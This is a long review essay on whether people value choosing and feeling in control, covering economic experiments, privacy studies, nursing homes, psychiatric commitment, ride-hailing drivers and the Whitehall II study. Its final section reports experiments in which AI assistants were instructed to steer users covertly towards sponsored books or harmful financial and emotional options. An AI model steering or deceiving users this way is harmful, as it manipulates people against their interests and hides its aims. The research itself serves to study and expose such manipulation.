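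In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) measure how much people value the right to decide, without asking them how good they think they are. One participant begins with the right to run a risky project that affects her own pay and another person's. She states how much effort the other person would have to put in before she would hand the right over. Her answer identifies two gambles that she values equally, one in which she decides and one in which he does. Later she puts a cash value on each gamble when nobody has to decide anything. For example, if she values the first at £10 and the second at £12, she must have wanted £2 more to make up for losing the right to decide. They found that a large majority of participants valued the right beyond what it earned them.

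But that right included a say over someone else's money, and a person may want power over others as well as control of her own affairs. The newest experiments avoid this problem. In *Choosing (not) to choose* (June 2026), Freundt, Herz and Kopp studied 1,422 people online and first found two options that each person liked equally, which also removes the differences in taste that complicate the yoked laboratory experiments.

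Their method has two steps. The payments were small, so to make the example easier to follow, each point in the experiment is treated here as worth a penny, more than ten times its real value. In the first step, Maya answers ten questions about two gambles. Gamble A never changes and offers a 25 per cent chance of £6 and a 75 per cent chance of £16, an average of £13.50. Gamble B pays £6 or a bigger prize with equal probability, and the bigger prize changes from question to question. If Maya prefers A when the prize is £22 and B when it is £24, the program narrows the range until it settles on, say, £23. Some of the ten questions check whether her answers are consistent.

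In the second step, the researchers tell Maya that either A or B, with its £23 prize, will determine her payment. Either she or another participant will pick between them, and the other participant gets the same fixed payment whatever happens. Since Maya likes A and B equally, it should not matter to her who picks. The researchers then ask whether she would pay various prices to make the pick herself, and in some questions they offer her a bonus for doing so. If she would pay 60p but not 75p, making the pick is worth about 67p to her, or 5 per cent of £13.50.

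That was also the average premium. At the real rate it came to less than 7p, so the result is good evidence that people value choosing for its own sake, but not that they value it highly. The people whose answers were most consistent, and whose gambles the researchers had therefore matched most precisely, paid a little more (5.6 per cent). Overall, 53.8 per cent of people would pay to choose, 19.1 per cent would pay nothing either way, and 27.1 per cent would give up money to have somebody else choose. On average, those who wanted to choose would pay 14 per cent of the gamble's value, and those who wanted to avoid choosing would pay 9 per cent.

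When the alternative was a coin toss instead of another person, the average premium fell by half, although 46.7 per cent of people would still pay something. Perhaps half of what people paid for, then, was avoiding someone else's interference. Similarly, Meemann found in *On the economic value of decision rights* that, for losses, the value people put on deciding was associated with a dislike of interference. That value also depended on how much was at stake, how risky the decision was and whether it concerned gains or losses, so any single percentage is a poor guide to other decisions. Freundt and colleagues add that people might also have paid to choose because they dislike leaving things to chance, and their experiment cannot separate the two motives.

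The result most relevant to felt autonomy comes from questionnaires that Freundt and colleagues gave the same people. These covered autonomous functioning, a measure from Deci and Ryan's work, along with people's beliefs about whether they control their lives, their confidence in their abilities and how much they like being in control. None of these was related to what people would pay. Freundt and colleagues take this to mean that perceiving oneself as autonomous and wanting to choose are different things. That seems right, though there is little reason to expect a strong link between a general questionnaire about someone's life and a few pence in a gambling task. In Meemann's experiment, people who valued deciding more also had a stronger preference for self-determination, but wanting to decide is different from feeling that one has decided.

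### Real control and greater exposure

Control can also mislead people about what they are risking. In *Misplaced Confidences*, Brandimarte, Acquisti and Loewenstein asked students to fill in a survey for a new campus networking website that would supposedly create profiles from their answers. Students could skip any of the 40 questions, some of which were intrusive. The researchers told 67 students that the site would publish their profiles, and the other 65 that it would publish half of the profiles, picked at random.

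Random publication gave students less control over whether their answers appeared, but it also made them safer, since each answer was half as likely to be published. Students nevertheless answered only 61.5 per cent of the intrusive questions when publication was random, compared with 80.8 per cent when it was certain. After accounting for the chance of publication, about 31 of every 100 intrusive questions would have led to a published answer in the random group, compared with 81 in the certain group. The certain group felt more secure, yet had accepted more than two and a half times the exposure.

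The random group was most reluctant to answer the intrusive questions, but wrote about as much as the others about their courses. This suggests they were protecting themselves, rather than seeing less point in writing a profile that might go unread. It is less clear that they were worried about losing control. Students in either group could keep a secret by leaving the question blank, so the random draw took away no power to prevent publication. The draw may have seemed strange, or made the people running the site look careless.

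A second experiment with 200 students supports the researchers' explanation, because students reported much less control when publication was random. It also varied whether students expected only other students to see their profiles or faculty as well. Students whose profiles might be published to other students were more concerned about privacy than students whose profiles would definitely be published to students and faculty, so their concern followed their sense of control rather than the likely audience.

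Brandimarte and colleagues also argue that having control over publication distracted students from who would be reading. When publication was random, students were clearly less willing to answer intrusive questions if faculty could see the site, but this difference was smaller when publication was certain. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, since the test comparing the two differences was only just significant. For the smaller difference, the paper reports a t statistic of 0.864 and a p-value of 0.052, which cannot both be right, because a t of that size in a group of 100 gives a p-value of about 0.39.

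The third experiment gave people more control instead of taking it away. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) summarise it as showing that explicit control over which answers would be published made people reveal more sensitive information. Their paper, *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes*, uses the finding to test whether language models can imitate people's privacy decisions. Carnegie Mellon University (2012), where the experimenters worked, announced that users with more privacy controls share such information "with larger, and possibly riskier, audiences". The first two experiments do not fully support that claim, because the researchers set the audience and students decided only what to answer.

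Brandimarte and colleagues explain how a real control can leave people more exposed by distinguishing between releasing information, other people getting access to it, and how those people use it. Privacy settings mostly govern release and sometimes access. Harm comes from use, which people have very little control over once they have posted something. The researchers think people concentrate on release because it comes first, because their attention is limited, and because they tend to overrate the importance of their own actions relative to other people's.

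Suppose a woman posts ten things about herself in a year, and each has a 5 per cent chance of being misused. She can expect 0.5 misuses a year. A new privacy setting reduces the chance to 4 per cent, which would lower the expected number to 0.4 if she kept posting ten things. But she feels safer and posts fifteen, so the expected number rises to 0.6. Although each post is safer than before, she is more exposed overall than she was without the setting if she posts thirteen or more things a year. The company that designed the setting now has more of her information and just as much control over how it uses that information.

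She may enjoy the extra five posts enough to justify the risk, just as a driver with better brakes may reasonably drive a little faster. But she can judge this only if she sees the risk accurately. Students who worried more about an uncertain audience of fellow students than about a certain one that included their teachers probably weren't seeing it accurately.

### What control is worth to the person who has it

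These experiments make people's reactions to control harder to interpret. Lind and colleagues' students rated a procedure more highly when they had been heard, even if it was too late to affect the outcome. Brandimarte and colleagues' students relaxed when their answers were certain to take effect, although this raised the risk. In both cases, people reacted to a sign of control, but the value of that sign varied. A company or council that wants people to feel comfortable could therefore offer the sign without any actual control.

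The economists' finding that people give up money to pick between two gambles they like equally doesn't show that actual control benefits them apart from the feeling it produces. A participant who pays to pick gets both the decision and the feeling of deciding, and she may be paying for the feeling. None of the experiments sold people a decision that secretly had no effect, to see whether they were just as pleased with it. If they were, the premium would be a price for felt control, which someone could supply more cheaply by staging the decision.

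People also set this price in advance, for something they expect to want, and they may be wrong about that, as Brandimarte and colleagues' students were about their risk. Some people may not gain from more control, since 27 per cent would give up money to avoid choosing, though they might feel differently if the other person were choosing their doctor.

None of these experiments measured wellbeing over the following weeks or months. The students judged the fairness of a goal they would soon forget, the gamblers risked a few pounds or pence, and the website's users answered questions without having to live with the consequences. Participants in the shapes game did not learn the results of their picks while deciding whether to delegate, so they could not discover that keeping control was costing them money and change their minds.

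## Field studies of institutions where others decide

Nursing-home residents, psychiatric patients, ride-hailing drivers and civil servants may live for months or years with decisions other people make for them. Field researchers have recorded how much these people could decide and how they felt or fared, over longer periods and on more serious matters than a laboratory allows. But the researchers could rarely choose who got control, so a difference between two groups may have another cause.

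### A talk, a plant and a film night

The psychologists Ellen Langer and Judith Rodin suspected that old people in nursing homes decline partly because they have almost nothing left to decide. *The effects of choice and enhanced personal responsibility for the aged* (1976) describes their test of this idea. The administrator of a Connecticut home held a meeting on each of two floors, telling fourth-floor residents that they were responsible for themselves and second-floor residents that the staff were responsible for them. According to *Study Langer & Rodin (1976)* in the World Database of Happiness, the researchers picked floors with similar residents and decided at random which floor would hear which message.

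Fourth-floor residents could also take a plant to look after and choose which of two evenings to watch a film. On the second floor, nurses gave out the plants and watered them, and staff decided which evening each resident saw the film.

According to Harvard Magazine's *Mindfulness* (2010), the fourth-floor residents were given control over decisions such as where to meet guests and what activities to do. But the home already let people see visitors where they liked, arrange their own rooms and complain, and the talk they were given mostly reminded them of this. The only new choices involved a plant and a film night, neither of which matters much to how a person lives, so the residents' actual control under the rules barely changed.

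The rules may not be the right test of residents' actual control, though. For a resident who had not known she could move her armchair to the window, the talk added an option in practice. Staff who heard the administrator urging residents to complain may also have taken complaints more seriously. The experiment cannot separate these effects from the effect of encouragement alone.

Between the week before the talk and three weeks after it, average happiness rose from 6.31 to 6.65 on the fourth floor and fell from 5.99 to 5.84 on the second. These figures come from only 45 people, about half of those who took part. Nurses judged that 93 per cent of the fourth-floor residents had improved, against 21 per cent on the second floor. People often cite Langer and Rodin's experiment for the benefits of control, but it added little actual control and did not significantly change how much control residents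 said they felt. More than a fifth of the residents said they did not understand what the researchers meant by control.

The study's most serious weakness is that each message went to a single floor. If a popular nurse had left the second floor that month, or an infection had spread there, the researchers would have seen the same pattern, and including more residents from each floor would not have solved the problem. They also had no comparison floor that heard neither message. Residents who hear that the staff will take care of everything may stop doing things they used to do, so part of the gap may come from harm to the second-floor residents.

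Popular accounts focus on the deaths. Eighteen months later, 7 of 47 fourth-floor residents had died, compared with 13 of 44 on the second floor, and Harvard Magazine credits the plants and the decisions with the difference. If the message had no effect, chance would still produce a gap at least this large about nine times in a hundred. The researchers had first reported the gap as far more statistically significant, and they published a correction in 1978. The corrected calculation still treats residents as if they had been assigned individually, although the researchers assigned whole floors.

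In a later and smaller study, *Effects of a Control-Relevant Intervention on Nursing Home Residents' Perceived Competence*, 14 residents heard a message stressing personal control and got actual opportunities to exercise it, while another 14 heard about the home's commitment to caring for them. The treatment again combined the message with the opportunities, so the study cannot show which mattered.

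Richard Schulz came closer to separating control from other comforts in an experiment published in 1976. Students visited people in a retirement home over about two months. Some residents decided when the students came and how long they stayed. A second group received visits of the same length and frequency and knew when to expect them, but had no say in them. A third group received the same visits unannounced, and a fourth had no visits. The residents who controlled the visits ended up healthier and more active than those with unannounced visits or none, but so did those who only knew the schedule, and by about as much. Control over something as minor and pleasant as a student's visit therefore showed no clear benefit beyond that of advance notice, though with only 40 residents the study could easily have missed a modest one.

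In 1978 Schulz and Barbara Hanusa reported on the same people 24, 30 and 42 months after the visits ended. Residents who had controlled or been able to predict their visits had declined sharply, while the others had stayed much the same. Loss of company cannot be the whole explanation, since the residents with unannounced visits had lost it too. The programme may have led people to expect a life they could plan, then disappointed them when it ended. Nobody in Langer and Rodin's home withdrew the freedoms afterwards, which may be why the two follow-ups had opposite results. The groups were small, so the decline may be a fluke, but it is a reason to doubt that an institution can safely raise people's sense of control temporarily.

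### Committed patients who did not feel coerced

Psychiatric commitment is a much clearer case of other people deciding, because the law lets a hospital keep a patient against his will. In the 1990s a research network funded by the MacArthur Foundation asked newly admitted patients in the United States how coerced they felt, and compared their answers with their legal status. The questions were more directly about power than those in the autonomy questionnaires. Patients said whether their own wishes or other people's had more influence on the admission, how much control they had, whether they chose to be admitted or someone made them, and how free they felt.

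Treffert (1999), in *The MacArthur Coercion Studies*, reports results for 157 patients. Of the legally committed patients, 35 per cent did not feel coerced into hospital, while 10 per cent of the voluntary patients felt coerced.

Some of the 35 per cent may have felt free because they were willing to come in. Of the committed patients, 56 per cent said they would have come in voluntarily if given the chance, and 22 per cent said that coming was their own idea. Treffert, a psychiatrist who ran a state hospital in Wisconsin, explains that officials sometimes commit a willing patient to arrange transport or settle who pays. Such a patient may be right that nobody forced him. He could not have refused, but he did not want to, so his case is close to that of the man with the burst appendix.

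Voluntary status is just as unreliable. Some patients sign the form because they have been told they will otherwise be committed, and others sign to keep a professional licence or a marriage. Treffert describes a man with a severe alcohol problem whose wife said that she and the children would leave unless he went into hospital. He signed himself in reluctantly and, 17 years later, still visited Treffert once a year to thank him. Patients who were still angry would presumably not visit, so Treffert would be less likely to hear from them. The man's admission was legally voluntary, but Treffert counts it as coerced care that worked. Part of the mismatch between legal status and what patients feel therefore arises because the legal category is crude and the feeling is fairly accurate, which makes legal status a poor measure of actual control.

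The MacArthur researchers reconstructed 171 admissions in Pennsylvania and Virginia to find out what made patients feel coerced. They interviewed the patient, the admitting clinician and a third person who knew the circumstances, read the medical record, and had coders judge whether each of nine things had happened. Legal force, threats, orders and shows of force, such as calling hospital security, were strongly associated with feeling coerced. Persuasion, offers made in exchange for admission and questions about what the patient wanted were not. Pressures and the patient's race together accounted for 43 per cent of the variation in felt coercion. African American patients reported less of it than others. The link with pressure may be somewhat weaker than it appears, because the coders' judgements followed the patient's own account most closely, and a patient who felt coerced may remember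 more threats.

The way people treat patients also seems to matter. According to Treffert, patients felt less coerced if they believed that others acted out of genuine concern, treated them with respect and let them tell their side of the story. The researchers call this procedural justice, and its effect resembles the benefit Lind's students got from giving an opinion too late to change anything.

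The feeling of not being coerced could be most misleading when a patient has been persuaded. Suppose a clinician has decided to commit a man if he refuses admission, but does not mention this and kindly talks him into signing. The man will probably not feel coerced, and his file will describe him as voluntary. Yet he would have spent the night in hospital whatever he did, and his signature only determined which form the hospital used. He is in the same position as the resident choosing a design for the square, and researchers could not tell this from his legal status or his answers.

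If the clinician did tell the patient his actual position, she would be saying that she will do something he does not want unless he agrees. The coders defined a threat this way, and threats are associated with feeling coerced. So in this case a clinician who wants low scores for felt coercion has a reason not to tell him. Treffert recommends persuasion and inducements over legal manoeuvres and force, which is sensible advice when the patient really could say no.

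Some patients also seem to approve of an admission while still thinking that someone else made the decision. *Patients’ Revisions of Their Beliefs About the Need for Hospitalization* draws on 433 admissions, 293 of them voluntary. Of 64 patients who at first said they did not need to be in hospital, 33 later said they had needed it. But patients' reports of how coerced they had been stayed stable. Philosophers who define autonomy as endorsing one's motives on reflection might expect patients to feel less coerced once they agree with the decision.

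### A hundred small decisions in a shift

Ride-hailing companies such as Uber leave their drivers many small decisions, whereas commitment depends on one large one. Lindsey Cameron, a management professor at the Wharton School in Pennsylvania, interviewed 63 drivers over five years and drove part-time for Uber for three. She explains her findings in *Is Algorithmic Management Too Controlling*, an interview with the school's online magazine, Knowledge at Wharton. In another interview with the magazine, she said that she never spoke to an Uber employee in those three years because an algorithm did the hiring, firing, evaluating and disciplining.

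On a typical shift, a driver may complete only a dozen rides but interact with the algorithm more than a hundred times. Many of these interactions give her a choice, such as whether to take a passenger or where to wait for the next one. Some drivers follow the app's rules and suggestions closely, hoping this will benefit them. Others try to manipulate it by switching it off and on, moving to busier areas, or declining several rides in a row to push up surge prices, the higher fares that apply when passengers outnumber available drivers. Cameron argues that both kinds of driver feel they have a choice and that both stay online, which is one of the company's main aims.

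These choices are real, since a driver who declines a ride does not have to drive it. But the company sets the fares, decides which rides to offer her and can change the rules she is trying to exploit. The mechanism works because the company cares little how any one of her decisions turns out, as long as she keeps making them.

A driver who turns down a $6 trip and gets a $9 one ten minutes later is $3 better off, and it probably feels like skill. But she has also waited ten minutes without pay, and the company set both prices. Her success gives her a reason to try again, so trying to beat the system keeps her working in it. Cameron defines consent as enthusiastic compliance with rules, and by that definition a driver who ignores the app's suggestions all evening consents as much as one who follows them.

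*Making out While Driving*, Cameron's related paper, examines how people find meaning in work without managers or colleagues. Knowledge at Wharton describes the mental games that drivers play to get satisfaction from an often lonely job. A game needs rules the player cannot change and moves she can choose, and the app supplies both. This does not make the enjoyment fake. People enjoy chess without any say in how the knight moves, although a chess player can usually afford to stop playing.

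Cameron calls such work a "good bad job" because people enjoy it or prefer it to their alternatives, while its attractions mask deeper problems. A simpler explanation for some of the enjoyment is that drivers can decide whether to work at all on a given day, which most employees cannot. A driver who says she feels in control may be thinking of that, and interviews cannot easily separate the effect of her flexible hours from that of the hundred small decisions. People who hated driving are also likely to have quit, and so to be harder to find for interviews.

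The companies' records could help compare felt and actual control, as conversation logs can for AI assistants. If drivers who decline many rides earned no more per hour than drivers who accept nearly everything, their tactics would give them a feeling of influence over their income but no actual influence. Even then, these drivers could be right that they control smaller things, such as whether they take a long trip before dinner.

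Workers can feel in control of a shift and still be disappointed with the work as a whole. *Selling the self* (Cameron, Conzon and Lam, 2025) describes how the platform economy attracts workers with stories of self-empowerment and entrepreneurship, although their experience is often nothing like that of a flourishing entrepreneur. A driver might therefore answer a questionnaire about the last ride quite differently from one about the last year.

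### Job control and heart disease in the civil service

Whitehall II is a better test of what years of low control do to people's health than studies of drivers' contentment, nursing homes or hospital admissions. The study began in 1985 and followed 6,895 men and 3,413 women, aged 35 to 55 at the start, who worked in 20 London departments of the British civil service. *Low job control and risk of coronary heart disease in Whitehall II* (Bosma, Marmot and colleagues, 1997) tested whether people with little control at work were more likely to develop heart disease. Job control here means roughly how much say and variety people have in their work, so civil servants who rated their own control were reporting their power more than their willingness.

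Unusually, Bosma and colleagues had personnel managers' ratings of job control as well as the workers' own. People with low job control were more likely to develop heart disease over the next five years or so, whichever rating was used. The odds of a coronary event were 1.93 times as high for people with low control on two occasions three years apart as for those with high control both times (95 per cent confidence interval 1.34 to 2.77). Bosma and colleagues found that employment grade, the standard coronary risk factors and negative affectivity (a tendency to see things gloomily) did not explain the association.

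The managers' ratings matter because some of the heart disease was chest pain that the civil servants reported themselves. Gloomy civil servants might overstate their chest pain and understate their control, which would link the two answers even if their jobs did them no harm. Their mood is much less likely to affect how managers rate their jobs. Assessed control therefore mattered in its own right, in the sense that it predicted illness without relying on the civil servants' own descriptions of their work.

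But people whose jobs give them real discretion usually feel in control too, so the protection could come from the control or from the feeling of it. To separate the two, researchers would have to compare civil servants who felt equally in control but whose managers rated their actual control differently.

Rank is the most obvious rival explanation, because junior civil servants have less control and also less money. *Contribution of job control and other risk factors to social variations* (1997) examines the link between rank and heart disease in the same group. Men in the lowest grades had about 1.5 times the odds of developing heart disease as men in the highest grades. Of the factors the researchers examined, low control at work contributed most to the difference.

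In the most extreme case, if everybody with low control were in the lowest grade and everybody with high control in the highest, a rough calculation suggests that rank alone would make low control look 1.5 times as risky. That is well short of 1.93, so rank probably does not explain the whole association, and Bosma and colleagues' adjustment for grade also suggests this. But 1.5 is above 1.34, the bottom of the confidence interval, so the calculation does not rule out rank as the full explanation. It also leaves out anything that nobody measured, such as poor health in childhood, which could both hold back a career and damage the heart.

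Later results are less clear about control. Bosma and colleagues found that job demands were unrelated to heart disease, but after an average of 11 years, high demands predicted it among the same civil servants, while low control predicted it less consistently. Studies that pool many cohorts estimate that job strain, the combination of high demands and low control, is associated with about 23 to 40 per cent extra risk of heart disease. An effect of that size is plausible and would matter across a workforce, but moderate unmeasured differences between people in good and bad jobs could also produce estimates like these.

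Random assignment matters more for some of these conclusions than for others. The MacArthur researchers did not need it to show that a third of committed patients did not feel coerced, because that only requires comparing patients' legal status with their own reports. Bosma and colleagues conclude that giving employees more variety and a stronger say may reduce heart disease. This predicts the effect of changing people's jobs, but their evidence compares people who already had different jobs. Measuring control before the new cases of heart disease appeared helps, but someone whose health was already declining unnoticed could have ended up in a less responsible post.

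Comparing people's own answers with their managers' ratings has another problem that even a much larger study would not solve. A manager who rates a clerk's job may not know that the clerk's supervisor lets her arrange her own day, but the clerk's answer takes this into account. Her answer could then predict her health better than the manager's rating does, even if only her actual control, and not her feeling of control, affected her health.

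## Experiments with AI assistants that steer choices

Researchers could not assign civil servants to jobs at random, but they can easily assign people to AI assistants at random. An AI assistant is a chatbot built on a large language model, a program that has learned from huge amounts of text how to hold a conversation. Researchers can write the assistant's instructions, give different people different versions and record every conversation, so they know whom the assistant tried to steer and how.

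An assistant is also better placed to steer choices than the designer of a form. A tenant whose 14 boxes came ticked read the same descriptions of the amenities as a tenant whose boxes came blank. Someone who asks an assistant for advice learns about her options from the assistant, which can describe some more attractively than others and adapt the descriptions to what she has told it about herself.

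### How far an assistant can move a choice

The largest of these experiments, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro's *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), recruited 2,012 Americans who regularly read eBooks and asked each to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles. Participants expected to receive the book they chose, but the researchers later found that they could not send the books and paid people the price instead. One in five of the books each person saw was "sponsored". The researchers picked the sponsored books at random, so they were no better on average than the others.

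One group used an ordinary search page that put two sponsored books at the top of every ten results. The other four groups described what they wanted to an assistant, which ran on one of five models (Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2, Qwen3 235b or DeepSeek v3.2) and answered each request with five books. In one group, the assistant only listed the sponsored book first, with the catalogue's own description. In another, it was told to persuade people to pick sponsored books. A third group had the same persuasive assistant, but the researchers warned people that it would promote some books and labeled those books "Sponsored". In the last group, the assistant was told to persuade people without their noticing.

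The table shows what each group did. The detection score is the proportion of sponsored books among those a person said the system had favoured. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero.

| Group | Picked a sponsored book | Noticed any bias | Detection score | Kept the book rather than take $1, before and after debriefing | Overall experience (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search page | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% | 33.1% and 31.8% | 3.85 |
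| Assistant, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% | 30.3% and 27.0% | 4.16 |
| Assistant that persuades | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% | 37.6% and 32.4% | 4.16 |
| Assistant that persuades, with warning and labels | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% | 38.8% and 33.8% | 4.03 |
| Assistant that persuades and conceals it | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% | 38.2% and 33.0% | 4.08 |

People choosing books at random would have picked a sponsored one 20 per cent of the time. Putting sponsored books at the top of the search results did not raise the rate detectably above this, and putting them first in the assistant's list raised it only a little. Persuasion nearly tripled the rate compared with search. The fairer comparison is with the assistant that used neutral descriptions, because those two groups differed only in whether the assistant tried to persuade. The rate was 34.4 percentage points higher with persuasion (interval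 25.4 to 43.3). If persuasion deterred nobody from choosing a sponsored book, more than half of the people who picked one from the persuasive assistant would have picked a non-sponsored book without persuasion.

Concealment made the assistant less effective, but 40.7 per cent still picked a sponsored book, about 14 percentage points more than with neutral descriptions. The five models did not differ significantly in any group.

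Salvi and colleagues also analysed how the assistants described the books. The assistants were nearly always more enthusiastic about the sponsored book and often linked it to tastes the reader had mentioned, while describing the other books briefly or with reservations. People were more likely to pick a sponsored book when the assistant had played down the alternatives. Extra enthusiasm showed no clear link with their choices, perhaps because it appeared in almost every conversation. The researchers did not vary these methods themselves, so readers who were already easy to persuade might have prompted the assistant to use them more.

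The readers had real control in other respects. They decided what to ask for, could ask again if they disliked the five books offered, and believed that their pick determined which book they would get. But they did not get a fair description of the alternatives. Every book stayed available, but a reader who hears only lukewarm things about four of them has little reason to choose any of those four.

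The sponsored books at least matched what readers had asked for. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested assistants that steered people against their own interests. The 233 participants imagined making either financial decisions, such as purchases, or emotional ones, such as how to handle a conflict. Each decision had four options, and the researchers considered one best and three harmful. Participants rated the options, talked to an assistant and then rated them again. One group's assistant tried to help. A second group's assistant had a hidden aim of promoting a harmful option, and a third group's had the same aim and a list of psychological tactics to use.

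In the emotional situations, people moved towards a harmful option in 12.8 per cent of cases after talking to the neutral assistant, and in 42.3 per cent after talking to one with a hidden aim. In the financial situations, the figure for the assistant with a hidden aim was about 62 per cent. The paper gives two figures for the neutral assistant, 35.8 per cent in its abstract and 28.3 per cent in its results, so the hidden aim added between 26 and 33 percentage points.

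Adding the tactics left these rates about the same (59.6 per cent in the financial situations and 41.5 in the emotional ones). Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden objective is enough without them, which is plausible because a language model's training data presumably contains a great deal of persuasion. But each group had only about 40 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect of the tactics.

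The neutral assistant also influenced people. In the financial situations, people switched to the best option in 31.7 per cent of cases after talking to it, compared with about 5 per cent after talking to either of the other two assistants. Many people took the advice of whichever assistant they had, and how they fared depended largely on what it was designed to do.

In *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (2026), Halimeh, Jannach and Müller studied steering towards sustainability, a goal that many people share. They ran two experiments with 529 people in all, one about instant coffee and one about hotels. Participants said what they wanted, and a recommender system found four products that fitted, two of which had a verified sustainability feature, such as recyclable packaging or an environmental certificate. A language model briefly explained why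 each product suited the person. One group read only that. For the other three groups, the explanations of the two greener products also mentioned the sustainability feature, as a plain fact, in more favourable wording, or with a statement about what most people choose.

Stating the plain fact left choices essentially unchanged. With the favourable wording, 69 per cent of people picked a greener product, and 67 per cent did with the statement about other people. Two of the four products were greener, so picking at random would give 50 per cent, and both wordings produced about twice the odds of a greener choice expected by chance. The choices were imaginary, but the result held for coffee, which people buy without much thought, and for hotels, which they usually consider more carefully. Telling people what others had chosen had not worked in Wachner and colleagues' request for five more minutes,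 so its effect may depend on what people are choosing.

Halimeh and colleagues write that their coffee explanations preserve users' autonomy by design, because they change the descriptions of the options and not which options are on offer. This treats autonomy as freedom of choice, which the persuasive bookselling assistant also preserved, since it changed only its descriptions of the books. The coffee explanations were better in that they were meant to stick to verified facts and promoted products that matched what people had asked for. Those differences seem to matter more for autonomy than whether every option stayed available.

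### What satisfaction and detection can stand in for

Salvi and colleagues showed that an assistant can change what a large share of people choose, but they did not measure whether those people felt that the choice was theirs. Their closest measure was the statement "I felt in control of the shopping process". They averaged the answers to it with answers about ease of use, enjoyment and so on into a single satisfaction score, and do not report its results separately.

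All four groups that used an assistant rated their overall experience higher than the search group did. Satisfaction was also higher with an assistant, but significantly so only for the one with neutral descriptions and the one that persuaded openly without labels. The comparison with search mostly shows that people enjoy describing what they want instead of typing keywords. Comparing the persuasive assistant with the neutral one is a better test of whether people minded the steering. Overall experience was 4.16 for both, and satisfaction was 4.16 for the persuasive assistant and 4.19 for the neutral one. People were also about equally confident that their book was a good fit.

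So the steering did not visibly lower satisfaction, but the average might have concealed a loss of felt control. The interval for the difference in satisfaction runs from −0.143 to 0.078. If the score averages four statements, and people with the persuasive assistant rated only their control lower, by half a point, the score would fall by 0.125, which is inside that interval. A half-point loss would be as large as the one people expected from a pre-ticked list of green amenities.

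Satisfaction is a weak substitute for felt autonomy. A reader can be happy with a novel her sister chose for her, and someone who insisted on choosing for herself may regret the result. Satisfaction can show whether people resented the experience or disliked the outcome, but not whether they saw themselves as the source of the choice.

Detection is more informative, because people who did not notice any steering have no obvious reason to feel that someone else made their choice. Among people whose assistant used neutral descriptions, 10.7 per cent reported bias, presumably because some people suspect it anyway or noticed the order of the list. The figure was 22.3 per cent with the persuasive assistant and 14.6 per cent with the concealed one, an increase that could be due to chance. If everyone who noticed bias because of the persuasion had rated their autonomy one point lower on a five-point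 scale, and nobody else had been affected, the group's average would have fallen by about 0.12 with the persuasive assistant and 0.04 with the concealed one. An autonomy questionnaire would probably have missed such small differences, even though the assistant had changed what many of these people chose.

This estimate assumes that people who noticed nothing felt no pressure, which may be wrong. An assistant that keeps bringing up the same book can be tiresome even to someone who has no idea why it does so. But the estimate may also exaggerate the loss, because people who notice an attempt to influence them do not always feel less free, as the experiments on defaults found.

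Sabour and colleagues asked participants whether their assistant had been helpful. In the financial situations, 97.5 per cent said the neutral assistant was, compared with 86.8 per cent for the one with a hidden aim and 78.9 per cent for the one that also had tactics. In the emotional situations, the figures were 87.1, 86.4 and 75.6 per cent. Sabour and colleagues call these ratings comparable and conclude that participants were largely unaware of the manipulation. In the emotional situations, the ratings for the neutral assistant and the one with only a hidden aim are comparable, but the fall from 97.5 to 78.9 per cent in the financial situations is substantial. Still, at least three-quarters of participants found even the two assistants that were working against them helpful.

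Some people mentioned signs of a hidden motive without being asked. In the financial situations, nobody did so with the neutral assistant, compared with 13.2 per cent with the assistant that had a hidden aim and 28.9 per cent with the one that also used added tactics. The tactics made the assistant seem less helpful and more suspicious without persuading more people. In the bookselling experiment, concealment reduced both persuasion and suspicion. In both cases, a company that cared about its ratings would have a reason to prefer gentler steering.

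The experiments on coffee and hotels found the opposite mismatch between ratings and choices. Plain information about sustainability improved people's ratings of the explanations but did not change their choices. The persuasive wordings changed their choices, made the decision feel easier and did not reduce their satisfaction with it. A designer could not have told from the ratings of the explanations which wording had influenced people.

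### Telling people about the steering

Evidence from defaults suggests that telling people they are being steered usually has little effect on what they choose, and the first result from AI assistants is similar. The warning and labels reduced the share of people who picked a sponsored book from 61.2 to 55.5 per cent, which was not a significant difference. The interval runs from a reduction of 15.2 points to an increase of 3.8, so the labels may have helped by more than the observed 5.7 points. The researchers also ran the labelled group in February 2026 and the unlabelled group in January, so the comparison lacks the full protection of random assignment.

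Only 39.9 per cent of the people who had a warning and labels said afterwards that they had noticed bias. Some may have ignored the warning. Others may have seen the labels but decided that a sponsored recommendation was not biased, as people do with adverts they consider fair. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people noticed whether a book was sponsored without connecting this to how the assistant talked about it. Readers can learn from a label that somebody paid to promote the book, but they have to work out for themselves that the assistant has been unenthusiastic about the other four for the same reason.

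After everyone had chosen a book, Salvi and colleagues also asked them whether they wanted to keep it or take a dollar instead. They then explained the experiment, identified the sponsored books and asked people to decide again. This is close to the test that Christman's account suggests, which few experiments on defaults have included.

The share of people who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in each of the three persuasion groups, by 3.2 points with the neutral assistant and by 1.2 points with the search page, though this last drop could be due to chance. Salvi and colleagues stress that most people stood by their choice, and see this as a sign that the assistant had produced real conviction.

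The five-point loss is larger than it sounds, because most people had already taken the dollar and had no book to give up. Across the three persuasion groups, 73 of the roughly 460 people who had kept their book (16 per cent) gave it up after the debriefing, compared with 10 of about 133 (7.5 per cent) in the search group. Some of the 73 may have picked an unsponsored book and changed their minds out of annoyance. If all 73 had picked sponsored books, the share of people with sponsored books who changed their minds would be higher than 16 per cent.

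"Conviction" also seems too strong a word for these choices. The books cost $7.40 on average, and more than 60 per cent of people in every group preferred a dollar to their book. Those who kept theirs mostly valued it at more than a dollar, and learning that an assistant had pushed a novel does not make the novel worse. A reader can reasonably keep a book she still wants to read and resent how she came to choose it. Salvi and colleagues asked about the book, so they could not learn about any resentment, and they did not ask anyone whether the choice still felt free.

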